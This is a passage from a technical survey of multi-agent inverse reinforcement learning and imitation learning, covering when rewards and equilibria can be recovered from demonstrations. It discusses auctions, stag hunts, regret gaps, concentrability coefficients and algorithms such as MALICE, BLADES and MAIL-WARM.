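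The definition requires the estimate to work against every possible set of opponents, "all $\pi_{-i}$", but it compares only the best payoffs a player could achieve, not the actions that achieve them. Suppose action A is worth 1 and action B is worth 0, whatever the others do, and the estimate swaps these values. The best achievable payoff is 1 in both cases, so the estimate passes for every positive $\varepsilon$, but a player who used it would always choose the wrong action. Conversely, adding 5 to every payoff changes nobody's behaviour, but the estimate then fails for any $\varepsilon$ up to 5.

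In Chicken, the definition makes the two learned rewards look about equally bad. The largest discrepancy is 1.255 for driver 1 and 1.267 for driver 2, both against an opponent who goes straight. But driver 1 can lose at most 1 by following its learned reward, while driver 2 can lose as much as 9.

It seems better to measure the loss directly. We can require that any strategy $\hat\pi_i$ that is optimal for $\hat u_i$ against $\pi_{-i}$ satisfies

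$$\max_{\pi_i} u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\hat\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and all } \pi_{-i}.$$

This version also means we only need to learn the payoff differences between a player's own actions within each column, not the payoffs themselves. Suppose each estimated difference is correct to within $\tau$ for every combination of the others' pure strategies. Averaging over mixed strategies can't increase the error. Since no switch is profitable under the estimate, no switch can actually gain more than $\tau$.

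### An auction with new bidders

Fu and colleagues tested whether learned rewards transfer to new opponents in a simulated first-price auction with four bidders. The bidders' mean values for the item were 1, 1.33, 1.66 and 2, and each bidder's value varied from auction to auction with a standard deviation of 1. Each bid was a linear function of the bidder's value.

After learning player 1's reward from equilibrium play, they lowered the other three means by 1, to 0.33, 0.66 and 1. They put the learned reward in place of player 1's real one, computed the new equilibrium and recorded player 1's payoff. They compared two reward classes. One was a neural network, and the other had a single parameter, the mean of player 1's value. An oracle that used player 1's true reward and a cloned strategy that kept bidding as before served as comparisons:

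| | Original opponents | New opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.257 ± 0.005 | 0.464 ± 0.006 |
| One-parameter reward | 0.252 ± 0.010 | 0.458 ± 0.003 |
| Cloning | 0.208 ± 0.055 | 0.386 ± 0.117 |
| Neural reward | 0.223 ± 0.026 | 0.366 ± 0.050 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over random seeds. The paper reports ten seeds in one place and five in another, but the gap between the neural reward and the oracle is clear either way. The difference between the neural reward and cloning is too small to be meaningful.

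The one-parameter reward earned 98% of the oracle's payoff against the original opponents and 99% against the new ones. The neural reward fell from 87% to 79%. Fu and colleagues attribute the fall to a reward that fits the observed equilibrium but misrepresents the game outside it, as in Chicken. This is plausible, although 13 of the neural reward's final 21 percentage points of shortfall were there before the opponents changed. Cloning earned 81% before the change and 83% after it, so its low payoff is mostly not due to the change in opponents.

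The smoothing that Fu and colleagues applied to their auctions also made this one slightly unusual. The payoff was

$$\big(v_i - b_{(1)}\big)\, \frac{e^{b_i}}{\sum_j e^{b_j}},$$

where $v_i$ is the bidder's value, $b_i$ its bid and $b_{(1)}$ the highest bid. A low bidder can win and then has to pay someone else's higher bid, so winning is unattractive when the rivals bid above $v_i$. This may be why Fu and colleagues expect player 1 to bid more aggressively against weaker rivals. In an ordinary first-price auction, weaker rivals are usually a reason to bid less.

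### Why the narrow class worked

The one-parameter class doesn't meet the expressivity condition, but it transferred well because the auction's rules for who wins and what they pay were already built into it. The method only had to learn how much the bidder valued the item.

Suppose a bidder with a value of 0.6 faces one rival, whose bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A bid of $b$ wins with probability $b$, so the bidder's expected payoff is $(0.6 - b)\,b$, which is highest at $b = 0.3$. Someone who sees the bid of 0.3 and knows the rules can infer the value of 0.6. With three such rivals, the expected payoff becomes $(0.6 - b)\,b^3$, and the best bid rises to 0.45.

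Even if an induced reward fitted to the original auction is exactly right, it remains $(0.6 - b)\,b$ when the auction changes. A bidder who uses it therefore keeps bidding 0.3, which earns 59% of what a bid of 0.45 would earn in the new auction.

However, the narrow class can predict badly if its rules are wrong. Suppose the bidder is risk-averse and maximises the square root of its profit times the probability of winning. With a value of 0.45, it also bids 0.3 against one rival. The one-parameter class would infer a value of 0.6 and predict a bid of 0.45 against three rivals, which would leave the bidder no profit. The bidder would actually bid about 0.39. The original auction would not reveal the mistake, because the model fits the bid of 0.3 perfectly.

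Fu and colleagues describe their approach as narrowing the class until different parameters always produce different equilibrium behaviour, at which point the parameters are called identified. They cite results that bidders' values are identified in several standard auctions under mild assumptions. Identification therefore favours a small class, while the expressivity condition favours a large one.

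### How small is small enough

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows when the payoff can be recovered from equilibrium play in two-player zero-sum games where both players receive an entropy bonus for randomising. Suppose the players have $m$ and $n$ actions and the payoff is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. The players' equilibrium probabilities give $m + n - 2$ linear equations for the weights, one for each action beyond each player's first. The weights are identified if and only if these equations have rank $d$.

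When the two players have $m$ and $n$ actions, one equilibrium can identify at most $m + n - 2$ weights. If each player has 101 actions, the payoff table has 10,201 entries, but the equilibrium gives only 200 equations.

Having few parameters isn't enough to identify a reward class, though, because identification also depends on how the opponent plays. In matching pennies, suppose the winner of each round gets $\theta$ from the loser, and $\theta$ is the only unknown. In equilibrium each player shows heads half the time whether $\theta$ is 1 or 1,000, so the rank is zero and the data contain no information about $\theta$. If the opponent instead shows heads 70% of the time, heads is worth $0.8\theta$ more than tails to player 1, and how often player 1 chooses heads reveals $\theta$.

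When the rank is too low, Liao and colleagues estimate the set of all weights that fit. When it is high enough, they estimate the players' probabilities and solve the equations by least squares. If the error in the probabilities is small, the resulting error in the weights is at most proportional to it.

### What randomised play reveals

The entropy bonus helps because it makes behaviour more informative. A player that always chooses its best action reveals which action is best but not by how much. With a bonus of weight $\lambda$, player 1 chooses action $a$ with probability $\mu(a)$, and in a normal-form game

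$$\sum_b \nu(b)\, u_1(a, b) = \lambda \log \mu(a) + \text{constant},$$

where $\nu$ is the other player's strategy. The difference in average payoff between two actions is therefore $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

But the left side is still an average over the opponent's actions. Player 1's payoff table has an entry for every pair of actions, and there is only one equation for each of player 1's actions. Freihaut and Ramponi derive a version of this equation with extra terms for games with states, and conclude that only the averaged reward can be identified without further assumptions.

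In experiments on a small game, rewards fitted to randomised play created no new pure equilibria and correlated better with the true rewards than rewards fitted to a Nash equilibrium did.

An earlier version of the paper by Freihaut and Ramponi includes a stag hunt that shows both the limit and a way around it. Both hunters get 3 if they go for stag together and 1 if they both go for hare. Otherwise they get 0. Hunter 1 goes for stag 78% of the time and hunter 2 does so 89% of the time. These probabilities fit $\lambda = 2$ for hunter 1 and $\lambda = 1$ for hunter 2. (The paper gives 0.5 for hunter 1, which doesn't fit, and has a sign error in one of the results.)

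Stag's average advantage over hare is then $2\log(0.78/0.22) \approx 2.53$ for hunter 1 and $\log(0.89/0.11) \approx 2.09$ for hunter 2. If we know that the two hunters have the same payoffs, we can write

$$0.89\, d_S + 0.11\, d_H = 2.53, \qquad 0.78\, d_S + 0.22\, d_H = 2.09.$$

The solution is $d_S \approx 2.97$ and $d_H \approx -1.03$, close to the true values of 3 and −1. It depends on assuming that the hunters have identical payoffs, which lets us treat them as one player observed with two different partners. Without that assumption, we have only one equation for each hunter's two unknown differences.

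Freihaut and Ramponi also show that the averaging causes no problem for the additive utilities discussed earlier, where $u_1(a, b) = f(a) + g(b)$. In a normal-form game, play against a single opponent identifies $f$ up to a constant, and the same $f$ applies against every other opponent. $g$ remains unknown, but it has no effect on player 1's choices. In games with states, $g$ can affect those choices, and they give conditions under which two different environments identify the whole reward up to a constant.

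### Learning from several opponents

Fu and colleagues call it a natural solution to observe the same player, with the same payoffs, against different opponents, but they don't test it. The calculation is the same as for the two hunters. Suppose player 1 chooses between T and B, and a rival chooses between L and R. Let $d_L$ and $d_R$ be the advantage of T over B against each of the rival's actions. With $\lambda = 1$, player 1 chooses T about 80% of the time against a rival who plays L with probability 0.8, and about 47.5% of the time when that probability falls to 0.3. The logarithms of the odds give average advantages of 1.4 and −0.1, so

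$$0.8\, d_L + 0.2\, d_R = 1.4, \qquad 0.3\, d_L + 0.7\, d_R = -0.1.$$

The solution is $d_L = 2$ and $d_R = -1$, so we can predict player 1's behaviour against any rival, including one who always plays R, a case nobody has observed.

If player 1 doesn't randomise, we only see it choose T against the first rival and B against the second. It is indifferent when the rival plays L with probability 1/3, so observing it against more rivals with probabilities near 1/3 would narrow down the switching point. As in the stag hunt, the switching point gives the ratio of $d_L$ to $d_R$, which is enough to find player 1's best reply to any rival.

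The rivals have to differ enough for $d_R$ to be estimated accurately. If each measured advantage is off by up to $\eta$, the error in $d_R$ can be as large as $2.2\eta$ when the rivals' probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3. When they are 0.8 and 0.7, it can reach $15\eta$, so small measurement errors can easily hide what the player would do against R.

In general, we need as many linearly independent opponent strategies as there are combinations of opponents' actions. With 20 drivers, each driver faces 524,288 such combinations, so this is impractical unless we know something about the payoffs. If a driver's payoff depends only on which road it takes and how many other cars are on that road, 20 sufficiently different traffic patterns are enough. A reward class can encode this kind of knowledge without fixing the payoff values.

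Player 1 also has to notice that its rival has changed. If it keeps playing as it did against the first rival, we would get $d_L = d_R = 1.4$ and conclude that it doesn't care what the rival does, when in fact it hasn't adapted yet.

A third rival that plays L half the time provides a check, since the advantage of T against it should be $0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. A very different measurement would mean that player 1 hadn't adapted, that its payoffs had changed, or that the model of its behaviour was wrong.

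### Exclusion restrictions

Someone studying existing records usually can't choose the opponents. Economists who estimate payoffs from firms' decisions often look for something that changes a rival's behaviour but doesn't directly affect the firm's own payoffs. The assumption of no direct effect is called an exclusion restriction.

For example, suppose a supermarket and its rival each decide every week whether to run a sale. If the rival's delivery costs rise, it might run fewer sales. If those costs affect the supermarket's profit only through the rival's decision, weeks with high and low costs work like observations of two different rivals, and we can solve the same pair of equations.

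If the restriction is false, we can get a wrong answer without noticing. Suppose the rival's probability of L falls from 0.8 to 0.3 as before, but whatever caused the change also makes T worth 0.5 less to player 1. The second measurement is then −0.6 instead of −0.1. Solving the equations gives $d_L = 2.2$ and $d_R = -1.8$, and the predicted switching point moves from 1/3 to 0.45. Two measurements always fit two unknowns, so we would need a third to have a chance of detecting the error.

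An exclusion restriction also limits the reward class, because it rules out every reward that depends directly on the rival's costs. But unlike a one-parameter valuation, it can leave the effect of the rival's action unrestricted.

### Moving players between groups

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, vary the opponents by regrouping the players. They assume that each agent has an intrinsic reward $r_i$, which depends on the state and its own action, and an altruism level $\lambda_i$, which is its concern for the others. (This $\lambda_i$ has nothing to do with the entropy bonus.) In a group of $n$ agents, agent $i$'s reward is

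$$r_i(s, a_i) + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1} \sum_{k \ne i} r_k(s, a_k).$$

A negative $\lambda_i$ means the agent wants the others to do badly. If we observe only one group, it can be hard to tell whether an agent helps a colleague out of kindness or because the agent benefits too.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing every agent in two groups identifies the altruism levels exactly and the intrinsic rewards up to a constant, provided the groups produce different enough transition probabilities. It is enough to have one more agent than the game has players and to observe three groups. In a three-player game with agents 1 to 4, for example, the groups {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {1, 3, 4} include everyone at least twice. The proof assumes that the agents play an entropy-regularised equilibrium.

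In randomly generated three-player games with 512 states, their best method had an altruism error of 0.352 when all 200 recordings came from one group, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. Spreading the same number of recordings over four groups reduced the error to 0.024, and the error in intrinsic rewards fell by a factor of seven. The change helped much less with a different method, which already assumed the same kind of equilibrium play that had generated the data. Its error fell only from 0.059 to 0.040.

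They also simulated a kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs, two of whom worked each shift. They used the inferred rewards to build artificial partners with altruism levels from −8 to 8, and compared each chef's payoff with what it would earn alongside a partner built from the true rewards. The average error was 0.330 with data from one pair of chefs and 0.025 with the same amount of data from all three pairs. Behavioural cloning had an error of 0.548. Haynam and colleagues' method, trained on one pair, had an error of 0.450, and raising the intended altruism of the partners it built sometimes made the chef worse off.

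These results depend on a fairly narrow reward class. Each agent has the same altruism level towards everyone, so the model cannot represent a chef who dislikes one colleague. Agents also have to know each other's intrinsic rewards.

Identifying altruism also requires a game with states. In a normal-form game, the other agents' terms in the formula don't depend on agent $i$'s action, so altruism does not affect its behaviour and regrouping cannot reveal it. In the kitchen, a chef can show concern for a colleague by passing ingredients, or hostility by blocking the cooking pot, because these actions change the state in which the colleague acts next.

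## Games with states, where no reward class is enough

In a Markov game, a player's actions also affect which states the other players face. This is why Fu and colleagues could prove Theorem 4.2 only for normal-form games. Their proof replaces the opponents one at a time and treats each replacement as a change in player $j$'s reward function. With states, the return of player $j$'s policy is

$$\sum_{s,\,a_j} \rho(s, a_j)\, R(s, a_j),$$

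where $\rho(s, a_j)$ is the expected discounted number of times that player $j$ takes action $a_j$ in state $s$. New opponents change $R$, as before, but they also change $\rho$. Utility matching compares the learned and expert versions of $\rho$ only against the observed opponents. A larger reward class makes that comparison stricter, but it doesn't add any new opponents to it.

For example, suppose player 1 can enter either of two rooms and always enters the left one in the demonstrations. Player 2's policy in the right room then has no effect on anyone's return, whatever the reward function. A learned player 2 can do anything there and still match the expert perfectly, but the match may fail if player 1 goes right.

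The replacement argument would still work for two farmers who each manage and see only their own soil and affect each other only through the market price, as long as the reward class contains every function of the year and the farmer's own soil and action. The year matters because the other farmer's average output can change over time.

### Errors in the simulated players

In a Markov game, IESAR has to simulate the other players using policies estimated from the demonstrations. Theorem 4.3 of Fu and colleagues bounds the effect of errors in these estimates. Let $\tilde\pi_j$ be the estimated policy of player $j$, and let $c$ be the largest total variation distance between any player's estimated and real policies in any state. If payoffs lie between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, and the single-agent method is $\varepsilon$-utility matching against the estimated players, then for every $R$ in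 the class

$$\big| R(\hat\pi_i, \tilde\pi_{-i}) - R(\pi^E_i, \pi^E_{-i}) \big| \le \varepsilon + \frac{2 r_{\max} (N-1)\, c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

(The theorem has $N$ in place of $N-1$, but the proof gives the smaller number.)

The proof first replaces the learned player $i$ with the expert, which changes the return by at most $\varepsilon$. It then replaces the estimated players with the real ones, which changes the distribution of joint actions by at most $(N-1)c$ at each time step. These changes accumulate, so after $t$ time steps the distribution over states and actions may be off by up to $t(N-1)c$. Summing these errors with weights $\gamma^t$ produces the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

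Two returns can't differ by more than $2r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is informative only if $(N-1)c$ is below $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this requires the estimated policies to be within 1% of the real ones for two players and 0.1% for eleven.

This accuracy isn't necessary in every state. Player $i$ follows the expert policy throughout the second replacement, so only errors in states that the experts visit affect the result, and we can measure those on held-out demonstrations. However, the theorem only compares a learned player among simulated experts with the real experts. It doesn't cover learned players who face each other, so it doesn't extend Theorem 4.2 to Markov games.

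### A perfect match with a large regret

Tang and colleagues show how badly a match can fail in a Markov game. As before, a mediator recommends actions to the agents. The game lasts $H$ steps, and each agent's payoff per step lies between −1 and 1. Let $J_i(\pi)$ be agent $i$'s expected total payoff when everyone follows the recommendations $\pi$. They distinguish two ways to compare learned recommendations with the experts':

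$$\text{value gap} = \max_i \big[ J_i(\pi^E) - J_i(\hat\pi) \big], \qquad \text{regret gap} = \mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi) - \mathrm{Reg}(\pi^E).$$

The value gap measures what agents lose if they all obey, and the regret gap measures how much more they could gain by disobeying. The two are equal for a single agent because a policy's regret is the best achievable payoff minus its own payoff, and the best achievable payoff cancels when we subtract one policy's regret from another's.

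With several agents, a zero regret gap can be a stronger requirement than a zero value gap. Suppose agents can deviate in any way, and the regret gap is zero under every reward function of the state and joint action with values between −1 and 1. Tang and colleagues call this set of functions a complete reward class. One such function gives a reward of −1 for one joint action in one state, and 0 otherwise. An agent can always avoid the penalty by deviating, so the regret is the expected number of times that this joint action occurs in this state. If the learned and expert regrets are equal for all such rewards, then each joint action occurs equally often in expectation in each state under both policies, so the value gap is also zero.

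The converse is false, as Tang and colleagues prove with a game in which two agents share a reward and each choose among actions 1, 2 and 3. The experts choose (1, 1) at the start and then follow a path with zero reward. If agent 1 chooses 2 instead, the game moves to a junction. There the joint action (2, 1) leads to a path with a reward of 1 per step, for a total of $H - 2$.

| | At the start | At the junction | Most that an agent can gain by deviating |
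|---|---|---|---|
| Expert recommendations | (1, 1) | (3, 3) | 0 |
| Learned recommendations | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | $H - 2$ |

An agent who deviates alone can't turn (3, 3) into (2, 1) under the expert recommendations, but under the learned recommendations, agent 1 can choose 2 at the start and again at the junction.

If everyone obeys, the game never reaches the junction, so the learned and expert recommendations produce the same frequencies of states and joint actions, and the same return under every reward function. The matching error is zero even for the complete class, but with 100 steps the regret gap is 98. More demonstrations wouldn't help, because none of them would include the junction.

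IESAR has the same problem. When it learns agent 2's reward, it holds agent 1 at action 1, so play never reaches the junction and agent 2's return doesn't depend on what it would do there.

In this game, high regret means that the agents have a reason to disobey. It doesn't mean that anyone is worse off than under the expert recommendations, because agent 1's deviation benefits both agents. In a zero-sum game, a similar deviation would come at the other player's expense.

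Bergerault and colleagues' guarantee for behavioural cloning avoids this problem by assuming that each expert's policy is a best response to anything the others might do. Player $i$'s expert policy then earns as much as any policy could against the learned players, so it is the only one we need to consider. When $i$ plays it and the others have learned their policies well, the game stays close to the states in the demonstrations.

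### When a complete class still helps

The example depends on a state that the experts never visit. Tang and colleagues therefore assume coverage, meaning that every state makes up at least a fraction $\beta > 0$ of the experts' play. They also assume that a single step of unusual behaviour changes an agent's expected total payoff by at most $u$ if the expert recommendations resume afterwards. If one mistake can cause a crash that ruins the rest of the game, $u$ may be as large as order $H$.

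Under these assumptions, they analyse their method for learning the joint policy, called joint IRL. If the reward class is complete and the learned and expert returns differ by at most $\varepsilon$ per step under every reward in it, then the regret gap is at most of order

$$\frac{\varepsilon\, u\, H}{\beta}.$$

The proof uses completeness to turn a match in returns into a match in behaviour:

1. For the complete class, the largest difference in return per step equals the sum of the absolute differences in the frequencies of states and joint actions.
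2. Averaged over the states that the experts visit, the absolute differences between learned and expert action probabilities therefore add up to at most $2\varepsilon$.
3. A deviating agent might spend all its time in the state with the largest error. Since that state makes up at least $\beta$ of the experts' play, the error there is at most $2\varepsilon/\beta$.
4. Each of the $H$ steps then costs at most $u$ times this error.

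A smaller class can fail at the first step, even with full coverage. Matching pennies has only one state, so $\beta = 1$. Suppose the reward class contains only the two players' true payoffs as functions of the joint action. A mediator that tells player 1 to always show heads and player 2 to toss a fair coin gives both players an average payoff of 0, exactly matching the experts. But player 2 could gain 1 by always showing tails.

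Even with a complete class, the bound is weak in large games. The fractions add to 1, so $\beta$ can't exceed one divided by the number of states. With 1,000 states, $1/\beta$ is at least 1,000. If $H = 100$ and $u = 2$ as well, $\varepsilon$ has to be about 0.000005 to bring the expression down to 1.

Joint IRL also loses an advantage that single-agent IRL has. Tang and colleagues bound the value gap by the order of $\varepsilon H^2$ for behavioural cloning and $\varepsilon H$ for IRL, because an IRL learner can practise in the environment and see where its mistakes lead. For the regret gap with coverage, both methods have the same bound, $\varepsilon u H/\beta$, and the paper constructs games where each method reaches this bound. Practice doesn't help here because the learner still can't see what the experts would have recommended in states they rarely visit.

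### Reweighting and asking the experts

Tang and colleagues propose two algorithms that remove $1/\beta$ from the bound. Both compare recommended actions directly in the states that a deviating agent would reach, without using a reward class.

MALICE works with existing demonstrations and still needs coverage. Let $\ell(s)$ measure the difference between the learned and expert recommendations in state $s$, and let $d^E(s)$ be the share of the experts' play spent there. For a deviation $\phi$ by one agent, let $d^{\phi}(s)$ be the share when that agent deviates and the others follow the current learned recommendations. MALICE minimises

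$$\max_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^E} \left[ \frac{d^{\phi}(s)}{d^E(s)}\, \ell(s) \right].$$

If a state makes up 1% of the demonstrations but 20% of play after a deviation, errors in that state count 20 times as much. When this weighted loss is at most $\varepsilon$, the regret gap is at most of order $\varepsilon u H$. But the weights can be as large as $1/\beta$, so a few recordings of rare states may largely determine the loss. Coverage therefore still affects how much data the method needs, even though $\beta$ does not appear in the bound.

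BLADES does not need the coverage assumption, but it must be able to query the experts. In each round, it lets one agent deviate, records the states that follow, and queries the experts for their recommendations in those states. It repeats this for every agent and every deviation, then trains on all the answers. Its bound is also of order $\varepsilon u H$. In the game with the junction, BLADES would reach the junction and learn that the right recommendation is (3, 3).

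Both algorithms are impractical as written because they loop over all deviations. A deviation specifies a response to each possible recommendation in each state, so with two actions and 10 states, an agent has $2^{20}$ deviations, about a million. With 20 states, it has about a trillion. Tang and colleagues leave practical versions to future work.

### Which states the data must cover

Coverage of every state is more than a guarantee needs, because some states may be of no use to a deviating player. In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut and colleagues replace it with a concentrability coefficient for two-player zero-sum games. Let $\pi_1'$ be a best response to the learned player 2, and let $d^{\pi_1', \pi_2^E}(s)$ be how often the game is in state $s$ when $\pi_1'$ plays against the expert player 2. Player 1's part of the coefficient is

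$$\max_{\pi_1'} \max_s \frac{d^{\pi_1', \pi_2^E}(s)}{d^{\pi^E}(s)},$$

and player 2's part is defined in the same way. The coefficient $\mathcal{C}$ is the sum of the two. It is large if a player who exploits the learned opponent would often visit states that are rare in the demonstrations, and infinite if the demonstrations never include one of those states.

They prove that, with probability at least $1 - p$, behavioural cloning from $n$ recorded games produces policies under which the two players' possible gains from switching add up to at most

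$$\mathcal{C} \cdot \frac{8}{(1-\gamma)^2} \sqrt{\frac{|S|\,|A| \log^2(2|S|/p)}{n}},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the larger number of actions. They also show that no method that relies only on recordings can avoid this kind of coefficient, even if it knows all the transition probabilities. Broad coverage may help to explain the low regret in Fu and colleagues' Keep-Away experiment, where the players started each game at random positions.

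*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) sharpens this result with a three-state game. From the first state, player 2 can move to the second, where neither player wins anything, or to the third, where they play a version of matching pennies that favours player 1. Expert players never reach the third state because player 2 would lose there.

Suppose, to simplify, that in the third state player 1 has a safe action that wins 1 from player 2 and an unsafe action that loses 3 to player 2. The expert player 1 knows which action is safe, but the recordings never include the third state, so the learned player 1 has to guess. If it chooses each action with probability 1/2, it loses 1 on average, and player 2 can gain 1 on average by moving to the third state. If it favours either action, it does worse in the game where that action is the unsafe one.

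Moving to the third state would be a mistake against the expert player 1, so a coefficient taken only over best responses to the experts is finite in this game, even though no method can learn from the recordings. The coefficient that matters is $\mathcal{C}_{\max}$, the largest value over all policies a learner might produce. When $\mathcal{C}_{\max}$ is infinite, in some games any method that uses only recordings leaves the players with possible gains of at least $(H-1)/60$, however many recordings it has.

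When $\mathcal{C}_{\max}$ is finite, any such method needs on the order of $\mathcal{C}_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ recordings in the worst case. If the experts reach the third state in one game out of 1,000, a player who always goes there makes the coefficient about 1,000. Getting within 0.1 of equilibrium takes on the order of 100,000 recordings, of which only about 100 include the third state. Behavioural cloning needs at most on the order of $\mathcal{C}_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$ recordings, ignoring factors for the size of the game, so its dependence on $\varepsilon$ is the best possible.

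A larger reward class can't overcome these limits. In the simplified game, the recordings are the same whichever action is safe, so a learner whose class contains both possibilities can't tell which is true. A smaller class could help if it linked the payoffs in the third state to payoffs the learner can infer from the recordings. The learner would then have to work out how to play in the third state from the learned payoffs and the game's rules. As with the auction and its new bidders, this depends on whether the class's assumptions are correct.

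### Asking the experts efficiently

If the experts can answer questions, the learner can avoid the concentrability coefficient without looping over every deviation. *Learning Equilibria from Data* introduces two algorithms that do this. To reach error $\varepsilon$, MAIL-BRO needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ questions and a subroutine that finds a best response to any policy. MURMAIL doesn't need the subroutine, but it needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^8$ questions. It repeatedly trains an opponent to lead the game into states where the learned and expert policies differ most, and questions the expert in those states.

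The later paper by Freihaut and colleagues reduces the rate to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so that halving the error only quadruples the number of questions. They prove that no algorithm can have a better rate. Their algorithm, MAIL-WARM, explores first and imitates afterwards:

1. Let the expert play as player 2. For each state and time step, give player 1 an artificial reward of 1 for being in that state at that time, and train it to get there.
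2. Choose one of the resulting policies for player 1 at random, play a game against the expert, and record the expert's actions. Repeat this many times.
3. Train the learned player 2 to predict the recorded actions.
4. Exchange the roles and repeat.

The artificial rewards only direct the exploration and don't represent anyone's goals. They ensure that the recordings include every state that player 1 has a reasonable chance of reaching against the expert. No policy for player 1 visits such a state and takes a particular action there more than $2|S||A|H$ times as often as the exploration does. This factor replaces the concentrability coefficient and, unlike it, is always finite.

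Freihaut and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 3×3 grid where two players race to a corner. The game has 72 states, one for each pair of positions. Behavioural cloning from recordings stopped improving well short of equilibrium, while MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM both kept getting closer, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries. The theoretical bound of order $H^7|S|^3|A|^3/\varepsilon^2$ is too large to be practical, because with 72 states and four actions, $|S|^3|A|^3$ alone is about 24 million.

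### Linear Markov games

A list of all states is impossible in most realistic games, so a learner has to generalise from states in the data to similar ones. Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, study this with features $\phi(s, a_i)$ of the state and a player's own action. In a linear Markov game, averaging over the other players' policies $\pi_{-i}$ gives

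$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(s, a_i, a_{-i})\big] = \phi(s, a_i) \cdot w, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})\big] = \phi(s, a_i) \cdot M(s'),$$

where $P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$. The weights $w$ and $M(s')$ may depend on $\pi_{-i}$, but the features may not.

The equation for payoffs resembles the expressivity condition for a linear reward class, restricted to a player's own payoffs. The equation for transitions adds a requirement that the expressivity condition lacks in a Markov game.

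How much this assumes depends on which policies $\pi_{-i}$ the equations must hold for. Viano and colleagues compare three versions:

- **Any Markov policy.** They attribute this version to Cui, Zhang and Du (2023). The features must work whatever the other players do, as the expressivity condition also requires.
- **Any linear policy.** They attribute this version to Wang and colleagues (2023). The features only have to work against players whose behaviour is itself linear in the features, such as those who choose the action with the highest weighted sum.
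- **The expert's policy only.** Viano and colleagues use this version in their main analysis. The features only have to work against the observed players.

In the earlier first-price auction with 101 possible bids, a bidder's own payoff needs 100 non-constant functions in the first version but only two in the third.

Viano and colleagues' proof for more than two players assumes the strongest version. But in its central step, one player deviates while the others follow their expert policies, so this step needs only the weakest version for transitions.

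Their concentrability coefficient measures how well the demonstrations cover the features that a deviating player would produce. Let $\bar\phi$ be the average features of a player who deviates against the experts, and let $\Lambda$ be the average of the matrix $\phi\phi^\top$ over the demonstrations. For a given time step and deviation, the coefficient is

$$\sqrt{\bar\phi^\top \Lambda^{-1} \bar\phi},$$

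and $\mathcal{C}_\phi$ is its largest value over time steps, players and best responses to policies that the learner might produce. (The paper adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to $\Lambda$ so that the inverse always exists.)

For example, suppose half the demonstrations have features (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1). A deviating player takes an action that nobody demonstrated, with features (0.5, 0.5). The coefficient is then 1, as small as if the action were well covered. By linearity, the action leads to each state with a probability halfway between those of the two demonstrated cases, so it can't lead anywhere new. If the action instead had a feature of its own, the demonstrations would contain no information about where it leads, and the coefficient would be infinite.

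If the transitions are exactly linear, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$d^{\text{deviation}}(s) \le \mathcal{C}_\phi \sqrt{d^E(s)}$$

for every state $s$ after the first step, where both sides refer to the same time step. If the experts visit a state with probability 0.0001 and $\mathcal{C}_\phi = 1$, a deviating player can visit it with a probability of up to 0.01. This is 100 times the experts' probability, so $\mathcal{C}_{\max}$ could be 100 while $\mathcal{C}_\phi$ is only 1.

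In a game with finitely many states and exactly linear transitions, a finite $\mathcal{C}_\phi$ means that the deviating player can't reach any state the experts never visit. $\mathcal{C}_{\max}$ is then also finite for the same set of deviations. Viano and colleagues suggest that $\mathcal{C}_\phi$ may help even when $\mathcal{C}_{\max}$ is infinite, but in such a game $\mathcal{C}_\phi$ would then be infinite too.

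### Expressive, but not too expressive

Viano and colleagues prove that behavioural cloning gets within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game with a number of recordings of order

$$\frac{H^5\, \mathcal{C}_\phi^2\, d\, B^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $B$ limits the size of the weights. (This leaves out logarithmic factors.) The features have to satisfy two competing requirements.

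The features must be able to represent both the game and the experts' behaviour. A single constant feature gives $\mathcal{C}_\phi = 1$, the smallest possible value, but it can represent a game only if the next state never depends on the current state or the player's action. The features must also distinguish the experts' actions from the alternatives. If they reflect only a player's own payoffs, two equally good actions get the same score, and the learner can't represent a player who is indifferent between them but always chooses the same one.

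But overly detailed features make it hard to generalise. With a separate feature for every state and action, any finite game is linear, but the demonstrations give no information about state-action pairs they don't include. Features should therefore leave out details that don't affect the value of an action. Under the expressivity condition for normal-form games, a larger class is always better, but in games with states an unnecessary feature can weaken the guarantee even with unlimited data.

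Having fewer features isn't enough by itself. In the 3×3 race, Viano and colleagues compared 288 separate features, one for each state-action pair, with 80 features describing the direction and distance of the opponent and the goal. Behavioural cloning fitted the demonstrations perfectly in both cases but stayed far from equilibrium. It succeeded with a small network of linear layers with 262 parameters. They take this as a sign that the network's coefficient is small, but they have no reliable way to calculate it in advance and report that their first attempts failed.

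Asking the experts removes the coefficient here too. Viano and colleagues' interactive algorithm rewards an exploring player for reaching situations whose features the data cover poorly, records what the expert opponent does there, and then applies behavioural cloning. It asks on the order of $H^7 d^4 B^4/\varepsilon^2$ questions, regardless of the number of states. In the 3×3 race it approached equilibrium with both the 288 and the 80 features, and faster with the 80. For such a small game the bound is no better than MAIL-WARM's, since $80^4$ is about 41 million and $|S|^3|A|^3$ is about 24 million. It is better in games with many more states than features.

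### Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect4

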